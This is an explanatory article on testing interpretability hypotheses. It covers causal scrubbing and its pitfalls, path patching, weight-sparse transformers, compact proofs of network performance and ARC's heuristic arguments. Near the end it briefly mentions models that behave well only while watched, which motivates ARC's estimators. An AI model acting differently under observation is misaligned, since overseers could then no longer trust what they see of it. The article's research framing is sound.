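In causal scrubbing, a researcher makes every change that should not matter if the hypothesis is right, all at once, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. In an interchange intervention, by contrast, the researcher changes something that should matter and checks that the output changes as predicted. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in their 2022 paper *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. Until then, researchers had designed a new set of ablations by hand for each claim, and readers had to judge whether the set was a fair test. Chan and colleagues wanted a procedure that derives the experiment from the hypothesis.

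### The hypothesis and the permitted swaps

A hypothesis has three parts:

- *G*, a graph of the network's computation, in which each node is a step, such as the output of an attention head, and arrows show which steps feed which;
- *I*, the interpretation graph, a simpler graph whose nodes are steps that people understand;
- *c*, a map that pairs each node of *I* with a node of *G*.

Every arrow in *I* must have a counterpart in *G*, and any part of *G* without a counterpart in *I* counts as unimportant. Researchers may first rewrite *G* in any form that gives the same outputs, for instance by splitting the residual stream into one term per head.

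The map pairs up nodes but does not translate their values, so the test uses *I* only to sort inputs into groups. Two inputs are equivalent at a node if *I* gives the same value there for both. A researcher may then replace the activation of an important node with its activation on any equivalent input, and the activation of an unimportant node with its activation on any input.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes three numbers. Under their hypothesis, node A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, node B checks the same for the second, and node D checks whether either condition holds. The third number and node C are unimportant under the hypothesis. The table shows which activations a researcher may swap between two inputs.

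| Node | Value for (5, 6, 7) | Value for (8, 0, 4) | Swap permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: first number above 3 | true | true | yes |
| B: second number above 3 | true | false | no |
| D: A or B | true | true | yes |
| C | none | none | yes |

One draft of the write-up describes D as "ANDing" the two conditions, whereas Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the version published on a forum, has "ORing". "ORing" must be right, because both versions swap D between these two inputs. With "and", D would be true for the first input and false for the second, which would forbid the swap.

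### Sampling from the output back to the input

The full test makes as many permitted swaps as possible in a single run. It starts at the output and works backwards. For the three-number network, one run might go as follows:

1. Pick a reference input, say (5, 6, 7). The test will compare the network's final answer with the correct answer for this input.
2. For D, pick a random input with the same value of D, say (8, 0, 4).
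3. For A, pick an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on A, say (4, 9, 1). For B, pick one that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on B, say (2, 3, 6). For C, pick any input.
4. Only the first number matters to A, so keep the 4 and take the other two numbers from a random input. In the same way, keep only the 3 for B.
5. Compute A, B and C from these mixed inputs, and D from the results.

A is true and B is false, so D is true, as it is for (5, 6, 7). If the network works as the hypothesis describes, it gives the same answer even though no part of it has processed the reference input. If B also depended on the third number, or C affected D, some runs would give a different answer.

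A node often feeds several later nodes, and each of them may require the first node's activation on a different input. Chan and colleagues therefore treat the graph as a tree, with a separate copy of the input for every path to the output. In GPT-2 small, a signal can pass through or bypass each of 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, so the full tree would have 2^24, or about 17 million, paths even without separating the attention heads. The algorithm follows only the paths that appear in *I*, so it never builds the full tree.

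Chan and colleagues prove that this sampling is as random as it can be while each node of *I* still receives its usual combinations of inputs. They use activations from other inputs instead of zeros or averages because they want to test whether a component carries relevant information, not whether the network could do without it. In their example, a network normally uses modules M1 and M2 but switches to a third, M3, when M2 outputs zero. Setting M2 to its average, which is zero here, triggers the switch, so performance holds up and M2 looks irrelevant. Replacing M2's activation with one from another input does not trigger the switch, so performance drops.

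The score compares three values of the network's loss:

loss recovered = (*L*_shuffled − *L*_scrubbed) / (*L*_shuffled − *L*_original)

*L*_shuffled is the loss when the network's answers are paired with the correct answers to other, random inputs. A score of 100 per cent means the scrubbed network performs as well as the original on average. Scores can be negative or above 100 per cent, and Chan and colleagues advise using them to compare hypotheses rather than treating them as true fractions.

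### The parenthesis checker

Their first case study is a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It classifies 99.99 per cent of random strings correctly. From earlier exploratory work, the researchers believed that it runs two tests. The count test checks that the string has as many opening as closing parentheses. The depth test checks that opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones at any point when the string is read from right to left. The string "())(" passes the count test but fails the depth test at the first step, because its last character is an opening parenthesis.

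The simplest hypothesis assigns the count test to heads L1H0 and L2H0 and the depth test to L2H1. To scrub it, the researchers ran L1H0 and L2H0 on two random strings with the same count result as the reference string, and L2H1 on a third string with the same depth result. Everything else that feeds the output came from a fourth, unrelated string. The scrubbed network's loss was 0.52. The original network's loss was 0.0003 and the loss with shuffled answers was 4.30, so the hypothesis recovered 88 per cent of the difference between them.

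| Hypothesis | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L1H0 and L2H0 run the count test, L2H1 the depth test | 88% | 88% |
| Improved version: the count test also requires the string to start with an opening parenthesis | 93% | 91% |
| Improved version, with L1H0 and L2H0 relying on the first parenthesis and on L0H0's output there | 88% | 87% |
| The same, with L0H0 storing the proportion of opening parentheses along one direction | 88% | 87% |
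| Improved version, with L2H1 checking the depth at each position separately | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with a correction for where L0H0 really attends | 84% | 88% |
| The detailed accounts of the count and depth tests together | 72% | 82% |

A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, so its score usually falls even if the added detail is nearly right. The hypothesis that scored 72 per cent is far more informative than the one that scored 93 per cent. Some details also lower the score more than others. In the depth test, a single failure anywhere makes a string unbalanced. When the researchers sampled up to 40 positions from different strings, they usually included at least one misleading signal, and the network classified most strings as unbalanced.

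Chan and colleagues could not tell from the first score of 88 per cent that the count test was slightly wrong, because strings that pass the simple version nearly always pass the correct one too. They knew to look for the difference because of their exploratory work. Some of the scores also depend little on the claim under test. The third hypothesis in the table gives L0H0 an important role and recovers 88 per cent, but when the researchers replaced L0H0's output on the relevant paths with its output on a random string, the score was still 84 per cent.

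The percentages look high because the baseline is so poor. The baseline pairs the original network's answers with the wrong strings, which produces a very large loss because the network is very confident. About 26 per cent of the strings are balanced, so always giving a 26 per cent chance of "balanced", whatever the string, would produce a loss of about 0.57, which counts as 87 per cent recovered on this scale. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the scrubbed network, which makes its mistakes with full confidence and so has a much higher loss. Accuracy is easier to interpret here. Under the most detailed account, the scrubbed network gets 82 per cent of strings right, while always answering "unbalanced" would get 74 per cent.

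### Induction heads

The second case study tests a well-known explanation of induction heads, which Nanda recognised in GPT-2 small from their behaviour on repeated text. Chan and colleagues used a small language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Suppose a text mentions "Dursley" and later breaks off after "Durs". The model splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". In the standard account, a previous token head in the first layer records at "ley" that "urs" came before it. When "urs" appears again, the induction head in the second layer finds the position with that record and copies "ley" to the output.

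A head matches a query from the current position against keys from earlier positions, then copies a value from the positions that match. The standard account is the hypothesis that the query depends only on the current token, the key only on the previous token head, and the value only on the token being copied.

The induction scores use a different scale from the parenthesis scores. The model's loss was 0.160 on tokens the researchers selected because induction often helps predict what follows them, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text. Each score is the share of this gap that a hypothesis recovers, first with one route scrubbed and then with all three.

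| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Every first-layer head contributes, but only through attention that does not depend on the text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Four first-layer heads run normally for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
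| 4. As 2, but for queries, three of those heads act as if they attend only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. As 4, with an allowance for unusual attention near quotation marks and a few common tokens | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account recovers only about a third of what these induction heads contribute. When Chan and colleagues described the experiment to some of the researchers who wrote the best-known paper on induction heads, those researchers guessed roughly the right figure. But a reader of the standard account would not know that these heads also match on several tokens at once and draw on most of the first layer.

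The third hypothesis scores highest because it permits fewer swaps. It leaves four heads running normally without explaining how they work. The fifth scores almost as high and explains more, although Chan and colleagues call it "clearly somewhat wrong". For instance, it puts tokens that follow "a" in the same group as full stops, but the previous token head treats the two differently. Causal scrubbing works best for refining hypotheses in this way. It showed the researchers which route was weakest and let them see at once whether a new idea helped.

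### Wrong hypotheses that pass

A low score is good evidence that a hypothesis is missing something, but a high score is weaker evidence that it is complete, because scrambling can improve performance as well as harm it, and a gain can offset a loss. In a simple example from Chan and colleagues, one head adds 10 to the correct logit, a second subtracts 3, and other components add 3. A hypothesis that includes only the first head explains the total of 10 perfectly but misses two real mechanisms. GPT-2's negative name movers work against the right answer like the second head.

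Splitting a component can also inflate a score. In the parenthesis study, Chan and colleagues divided the input to L2H1 at each position into several terms and drew each from a different string. This made the hypothesis more specific, yet its score rose from 77 to 84 per cent because mixing the terms diluted the misleading signals. The researchers reject the improvement because the same hypothesis also permits drawing all the terms from one string, which gives 77 per cent.

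In a more extreme example, the scrubbed model does much better than the real one. The model must guess one bit of a scrambled number, which it has no way to work out. In easy rounds, a right answer scores 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right answer scores 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The model sensibly guesses in easy rounds and says "I don't know" in hard ones, averaging 0.25 points. Suppose a researcher wrongly proposes that the model gives its guess in easy rounds and the correct answer in hard ones. To scrub a hard round, the test swaps in an input whose supposed output is that round's correct answer. Half the time, this input is an easy round in which the model guesses that bit, so the scrubbed model scores 10 points. Its overall average rises to about 2.6 because the false hypothesis supplies correct answers that the model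 could not work out.

Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small hand-built programs whose correct explanations they knew. The first program added four digits in a fixed order, and they tested a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. Causal scrubbing ranked the hypotheses sensibly. Those that described the same computation as the program had a loss of about zero, and the loss grew with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong.

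Other programs exposed failures. One was supposed to add up a list of numbers but always added 2 too many, so its error was always 2. The last number in each list was either 1 or −1. Scheurer and colleagues tested the false hypothesis that the program ignores this last number, which permits swapping it at random:

| Change to the last number | How often | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
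| No change | 50% | 2 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |

Half the individual answers have changed, but the average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100 per cent of the loss. Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation. It is more likely when the original network makes many mistakes, because random changes are then more likely to reduce the error. The failure in another of their examples is less informative because the original program did no better than chance, so there was no performance for a hypothesis to explain.

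They also point out that the test checks each node of *I* only by its inputs and outputs. If a single node stands for "sorts the list", the hypothesis passes whichever sorting method the network uses. To test for a particular method, a researcher can write out its steps as separate nodes. A reader may mistake a coarse hypothesis for a detailed one because the obvious algorithm comes to mind.

### Shlegeris's reply and the adversarial version

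Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, replied in the comments that people should think of it as a way to calculate a prediction. Anyone who proposes a hypothesis is committed to predicting that making all the permitted swaps together will leave average performance unchanged. False hypotheses can imply true predictions, so some of them pass. He regretted that the team had presented the method as a test of hypotheses, but he mostly rejected the complaint that it is too strict. He did not see how a hypothesis could be true if it implies that the swaps are harmless and they turn out to be harmful, although he was less sure how to interpret a middling score.

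This is a good reply to critics who find the method too harsh, and it is also a guide to using the results. A failure refutes the exact hypothesis tested, but how much a pass supports the hypothesis depends on how likely a false one was to pass too.

Shlegeris also suggested an adversarial version of the test. The fullest set of swaps is only one of many experiments that a hypothesis permits, so a critic could search for the experiment that makes the hypothesis look worst. In his version, the critic proposes a second hypothesis, and the test makes only the swaps that both hypotheses permit. This handles the split terms in the parenthesis study, because the critic can require that they be sampled together.

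Letting a critic choose how to group the inputs would not catch the program that adds 2 too many. Whatever the grouping, random swaps within a group turn 1 into −1 as often as the reverse, so the average error stays at 2. Another commenter proposed a stronger test, in which the critic picks the single worst replacement. If the critic always replaces the last number with 1, the error is 4 for half the lists and 2 for the rest, so the average rises to 3 and the test rejects the false hypothesis. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that looking at the worst experiment would avoid the failures in their main examples, but expected it to be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

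A simpler remedy is to compare the scrubbed and original networks on each input. Scheurer and colleagues recommended this and said that researchers at Redwood had begun to do it. One commenter thought that comparing averages threw away most of the evidence. The argument for averages was that a network's output contains random interference between features, which an explanation of why the network performs well should not have to reproduce. The commenter replied that a component that looks like noise on one set of inputs might matter a great deal on another. The commenter's argument is the better one for anyone who wants to know how a network will behave in new situations.

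Chan and colleagues had already proposed adversarial checks in the original write-up, but they had found an obstacle. Researchers may rewrite the network's graph, so a critic may want to rewrite it in a way that does not fit the original hypothesis, and nobody knew how to combine the critic's version with that hypothesis. They also doubt that any efficient procedure could reject every false explanation.

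### Strictness compared with causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing counts as a test of causal abstraction. A member of the Redwood team said that they had known the earlier work by Geiger's group but had forgotten to cite it, and that they considered their own method importantly different. The two tests catch different mistakes, and neither is stricter in every case.

In the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, the researcher might leave out of the hypothesis a component that carries *z* to the output. An interchange intervention on *x* + *y* leaves that component at its normal value for the base input, so the swaps succeed. Causal scrubbing treats the omission as a claim that the component doesn't matter, so it replaces the component's activation with one from a random input, and the network gives wrong answers.

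Suppose two locations both hold *x* + *y*, and a researcher believes that the network averages them, when it actually uses only the first. Causal scrubbing replaces each activation with one from an input with the same sum, so the output stays the same and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. In an interchange intervention, the researcher would put a different sum into the second location only. The hypothesis predicts that the output will change by half the difference between the sums, but it doesn't change, so the hypothesis fails. Causal scrubbing tests only whether the differences the hypothesis ignores are harmless, not whether an important component has the effect attributed to it.

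Unlike causal scrubbing, interchange intervention accuracy checks whether each answer matches a prediction, so it is much less exposed to cancellation than an average loss. The network that always adds 2 too many would fail on every input if it had to match the output of the false small model.

### Why researchers seldom run the full test

In a later review of the project, Shlegeris said there had been little follow-up, partly because the method is somewhat annoying to implement. He added that it makes explanations look bad, so researchers have little incentive to get it working. He thought the explanations really were unimpressive, but said the team had not persuaded many others that a low score reveals an important flaw, and that the field was not very focused on checking faithfulness.

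Redwood's own experience fits this account. The team applied the method to the IOI circuit and got results that Shlegeris called mediocre. A few months after publishing, it gave up interpretability research, partly because of such results. Shlegeris now thinks that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy size, and that researchers should instead judge their methods by how well they do on practical tasks. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) discusses the same disagreement at length, and one of its opening statements calls for projects that measure usefulness directly and compare interpretability with other methods.

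Shlegeris had become pessimistic about the whole field when he gave his account, and another researcher replied that he understated the method's use. The researcher said that causal scrubbing had worked fairly well on many tiny models. He or she had applied it to a published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), and the explanation held up well. Other people had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles. But the researcher agreed that low scores were part of the reason the method was not more widely adopted.

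The case studies suggest further reasons. A researcher has to write out the interpretation graph, decide which unimportant parts to draw from the same input, and rewrite the network so that the two graphs match. Chan and colleagues found this work valuable, but they had in-house software for it and chose behaviours that a simple algorithm can produce. Even then, there was no agreed threshold for the resulting scores, which they report were "not obviously good or bad, only better or worse" than others. Adding correct but imperfect detail to an interpretation also usually lowers its score, which makes it harder to publish a detailed mechanism with a high score.

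### Simpler tests of the same kind

Researchers can drop the most demanding part of the method, explaining what each node means, and keep the rest. Each node of *I* then repeats what the network computes there, so important nodes have no equivalent inputs to swap in, and researchers make replacements only on the paths that the hypothesis omits. This is path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to trace one route at a time through GPT-2. Most of the induction head experiments take this form. Causal scrubbing and the IOI study influenced each other, and Chan and colleagues name the study as a strong inspiration for their method.

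Path patching tests which routes matter, but not what information they carry. In the parenthesis checker, it could support the claim that L2H1 affects the output directly, but not the claim that this head checks the depth rather than something else. Path patching is a much easier test than causal scrubbing because it leaves out the part that could support a claim about a component's role.

A computer can also investigate this simpler question alone. ACDC, a method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, repeatedly tries removing connections between components and discards those whose removal makes little difference to performance on a task. It produces a circuit without labels. Nobody has to propose an algorithm first, so ACDC is closer to exploration than to a test of a stated explanation.

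Current work often scores such circuits in a similar way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) replaces the activation on every connection outside the circuit with its value on a corrupted prompt, and measures how far the predictions move. It also reports a looser test, where a component with even one connection in the circuit may send its normal output along all its connections. A circuit can score well on this test because information travels along connections outside the circuit. The choice of replacement also matters. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effects of fixed sets of heads both by removing them and by patching in both directions, because it does not assume that a circuit stays the same across methods of intervention.

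The full test remains a reference point in the literature. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues name causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate a causal claim. A paper can also cite the full test as a standard but report an easier measurement, and how useful that is depends on how clearly the paper describes the difference between the two.

### Weight-sparse transformers

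In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make networks easier to explain by training them differently. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero, so each neuron has few connections and it is harder for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

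The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. A node is a single neuron or channel, a much smaller unit than the attention heads of the IOI circuit. The researchers fixed every node outside this set at its average activation over the training data. They also rescaled the circuit's final logits to correct its confidence, but say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

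Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of the same general ability. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early neuron detects a quotation mark and another records which kind. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Removing a circuit's few nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient under this kind of ablation.

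Their best evidence is a successful prediction about new inputs. In one model, the circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a nested list. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as flat, while an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it treat a flat list as nested. Both changes caused the predicted errors. The dilution worked on the complete model as well as the extracted circuit, and also on ordinary dense models of similar ability, so the choice of ablation cannot explain the result.

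Gao and colleagues nevertheless write that their circuits "are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". They divide the standard into two conditions:

- **Equivalent values must be interchangeable.** If a neuron is supposed to signal only whether a variable holds a string, its exact strength should not matter. The researchers tested this by forcing each node to take one of just two values. Some tasks survived this but others did not. In the bracket circuit, for example, one node takes three meaningful values, for text outside a list, in a list and in a nested list.
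- **Irrelevant nodes must tolerate any of their normal values.** Averages are a weaker test. Early experiments showed that replacing irrelevant nodes with values from random inputs was much harder to survive, even without the first condition.

They defend the easier test by arguing that substituting an average is more likely to harm performance than to improve it, so it should seldom make a circuit look better than it is. They also chose not to patch between paired prompts because, in one task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching cannot reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name. Averages over the whole training set do reveal it. In early experiments, patching also gave better scores for less satisfactory circuits.

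The second argument is strong, but only against narrow pairs of prompts. Causal scrubbing can draw replacements from the whole dataset, which also avoids the problem. The first argument does not cover Chan and colleagues' network with the backup module. In that network, a circuit of M1 and M3 would perform well with M2 set to its average, although the intact network uses M1 and M2. The additional check would not expose the mistake either, since removing M1 and M3 also ruins performance. GPT-2's backup name movers show that real networks can contain this kind of redundancy. Gao and colleagues say only that their check makes such problems less likely, and conclude that full confidence will ultimately require some form of causal scrubbing.

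The sparse models that yield these small circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and the researchers do not expect the approach to reach the most capable models. They chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each. They have also begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned translations between their activations. In a first experiment, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit in a second task had a weaker effect.

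## Proofs about network behaviour as a measure of understanding

Causal scrubbing can give a false hypothesis a perfect score when errors cancel out. A valid proof that a network answers at least 95 per cent of inputs correctly rules this out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to grade explanations. Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is and requires no understanding of how it works, but takes a huge number of steps. Someone who understands the network should be able to skip most of the inputs. The shorter the proof and the higher the accuracy it guarantees, the better the understanding behind it.

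Most earlier formal verification of neural networks dealt with local questions, such as whether a small change to one input could alter the answer, and usually relied on the network's architecture alone. Gross and colleagues instead prove statements about average performance over all possible inputs, using what they have learned about the trained weights.

### The largest of four numbers

The researchers trained 151 networks, from different random starting points, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

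The last position attends to all four numbers, and each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. The head then copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number usually ends up with the highest logit. The direct path from the last number to the output has little effect.

Each proof has two parts. One is a program *C* that computes a bound from a network's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that, for every network *M* of this type,

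*C*(*M*) ≤ accuracy of *M*

Gross and colleagues measure the length of the proof by how much computation *C* requires. They wrote 102 versions of *C*, which use different amounts of knowledge about the mechanism.

The cubic proof relies on the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. To cover the input (40, 12, 7, 30), the proof only needs to check simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers and only one other number, such as (40, 12, 12, 30) and (40, 7, 7, 30). If the network gets all of these right, it also gets the original input right. There are 87,360 combinations of a largest number, a last number no greater than it, and one other number smaller than the largest. Each combination needs a few checks because the other number can appear more than once. The proof assumes the least favourable order.

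The sub-cubic versions avoid going through all these combinations. Attention falls so steeply that a number well below the largest hardly affects the output. The proof therefore groups all such numbers together and assumes the worst one every time, which leaves at most 2,080 pairs of largest and last numbers. It counts an input as wrong if another number comes too close to the largest. In the network the researchers studied most closely, this rule alone counts about 6.9 per cent of inputs as wrong.

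| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention and direct path | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| The same, with the cheapest bound on attention errors | 2^21 | 28.3% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof reduces the operations by another factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The last two proofs use more of the mechanism but remove almost no further operations at this network size. Their reductions would matter more in larger networks, but the copying step would still need a full matrix multiplication, which the researchers could not avoid.

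The averaging trick addresses a common reason that proofs give looser bounds than necessary. Suppose one part of a network adds a number between 0 and 10 to a score, and another part subtracts the same number. The net effect is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately has to allow for −10. The trick moves the predictable portion of one part's contribution into the other's before taking worst cases.

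The approach is most impressive on longer inputs. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, there are 2^120 possible inputs, and running them all would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof guarantees 88.4 per cent accuracy in under two minutes. Average accuracy alone would not justify the effort, since a test on 10,000 random inputs gives a much closer estimate, but the proof also provides certainty about inputs that nobody will ever sample.

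The proofs leave a small gap because they apply to exact real numbers, while computers round. Gross and colleagues leave this difference to future work.

### Small errors that add up

A proof, unlike an ordinary ablation, has to allow for the worst values that the unexplained parts of a network could take. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. As a result, a proof can't overstate the network's performance, but the performance it guarantees can be far below the actual level.

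The attention scores show the problem. They come from a product of four matrices, nearly all of which is one simple pattern in which larger numbers get higher scores. In the network the researchers studied most closely, this pattern has a strength of about 7,440, compared with about 15 for the next strongest. They removed the leading patterns from each matrix and asked how much the remainder could change the difference between two scores. For comparison, raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7.

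| Method of bounding the remainder | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply out the matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Row-by-row bound, multiplying only some of the matrices | 5.67 |
| Row-by-row bound, multiplying none of them | 97 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

The true remainder is too small to make the network prefer a number to the one above it. A bound of 43 allows for a mistake of six places, and a bound of 2,732 is useless. Each matrix contributes only a little noise, but a proof that handles them separately has to assume that the noise in each lines up with the noise in the next in the most damaging way. When the researchers replaced the bound of 5.67 with one of 97, which takes less compute to calculate, the guaranteed accuracy for this network fell from 63.5 to 29.3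 per cent.

Gross and colleagues call this compounding structureless error and regard it as a key obstacle to short proofs. Multiplying just four matrices caused serious trouble here, and a large language model multiplies hundreds. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why noise doesn't build up across layers. If so, automating the search for proofs would save human labour but wouldn't solve the problem, because a short proof might not exist.

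### Modular addition and groups

Later work extended the method to networks with MLPs, although still on small mathematical tasks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that do modular addition and treats the MLP's neurons as points along a curve. Adding up their outputs is like estimating the area under the curve with thin rectangles, and calculus gives the area exactly. The error of the estimate depends on how much the curve changes between neighbouring neurons, so a single calculation can bound it for all inputs at once. A simpler proof would treat the MLP as a black box and run it on every input.

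A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to apply such rules. They concluded, from four lines of evidence, that the networks represent each member as a matrix, multiply the matrices and convert the result back. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that this and another earlier account left much of the networks' internal structure unexplained. Its own account led to compact proofs for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed did not fit the account, so even failed attempts at a proof helped identify networks that seemed to need a different explanation.

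Some proofs in this area concern idealised networks rather than trained ones. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that certain networks for modular addition, built from square and cosine waves, almost surely reach perfect accuracy as their width grows without limit. This shows that the proposed algorithm works, but whether a trained network uses it depends on how closely that network resembles the construction.

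### What a bound says about an explanation

A proof can guarantee a network's performance without explaining how the network works. The brute-force proof, for example, gives the best guarantee because it runs every input and establishes the exact accuracy, but it provides no explanation. To measure how much a proof leaves unexplained, Gross and colleagues count the values it has to fill in by direct checking. The count is 2^30 for the brute-force proof (one value for each of 64 outputs on each of 64^4 inputs), about 2^14 for the cubic proof, and 2^12 or 2^13 for the sub-cubic ones.

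A wrong explanation can loosen a valid bound but cannot make it false, so the guarantee still holds. Bounds are harder to use for grading explanations, because a bound can also be loose for other reasons, such as a clumsy proof. The averaging trick raised the guaranteed accuracy of the sub-cubic proof from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent, while the basic explanation in terms of attention and copying stayed the same.

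The best evidence that bounds track the quality of an explanation comes from comparing networks under the same proof. One group of proofs assumes that attention follows a single pattern, and guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for networks that fit this assumption more closely. The correlation was moderate, accounting for 41 per cent of the variation, and the networks were very simple. Across different proofs, those that use more understanding tend to give looser bounds, because they are shorter and so lose more detail.

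A tight bound from a short proof supports the facts that the proof relies on, but these may not include the facts a human reader cares about. The attention proof relies only on the fact that one pattern dominates. Gross and colleagues noticed that the pattern also rises steadily with the size of the number, which makes the mechanism understandable. They point out that the proof does not need this observation, so an automated search for compact proofs could not be expected to find it. They also report that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights into the networks.

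Other researchers evaluate the explanation more directly. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out axioms that a description must satisfy to count as an approximate step-by-step account of what a network computes. They apply these axioms to an earlier interpretability study and to a transformer that solves a logic problem. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, measure faithfulness and complexity separately and treat finding an explanation as a trade-off between them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) similarly values compact proofs because they reward accuracy through the bound and simplicity through the proof's length.

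### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for typical-case guarantees instead of worst-case ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. The main idea behind ARC's research, the heuristic argument, comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) and also influenced causal scrubbing. A heuristic argument treats two quantities as independent unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

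Heuristic arguments and proofs can treat noise differently. Suppose a network makes 100 small errors, each of size 1 and equally likely to be positive or negative. Without further information, a proof has to allow for a total error of 100. If the errors are independent, the typical total is only about √100 = 10. A heuristic argument can use the smaller figure without proving independence, which compounding error prevents a compact proof from doing.

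The drawback is that the estimate can be badly wrong. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 progress report from the Alignment Research Center, gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18 if the conditions are independent, but 10^−6, a trillion times higher, if they always occur together. Someone who discovers the connection can add it to the argument and revise the estimate, whereas a valid proof never needs this kind of revision.

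These estimates also differ from testing on a sample. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs, and nothing known about its structure suggests an average other than 0. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. ARC's kind of estimate counts only the 100 known cases and stays close to 0 until someone finds a structural reason for the pattern. ARC takes this approach because it is worried about models that behave well whenever someone is watching, though the result seems perverse for an ordinary network. ARC calls such estimates mechanistic but has no formal definition of the word.

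Christiano, Neyman and Xu left open whether any estimator could meet all of their requirements, and *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) continued the search for formal rules. In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. This is a conjecture that some mechanistic estimator, given a suitable explanation of the network, can estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Sampling *N* random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by *N*. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's weights. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer to a single question, the estimator has to do well on average over many related questions.

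ARC does not require that people be able to read this explanation, and expects it to be in a formal language and possibly as incomprehensible as the network itself. An explanation could therefore pass ARC's test and still be useless to a researcher who wants to know, in words, what an attention head does.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, shows how hard the test is to pass even when the networks are tiny. These recurrent networks read a list one number at a time and must find the position of the second-largest number.

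| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | over 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

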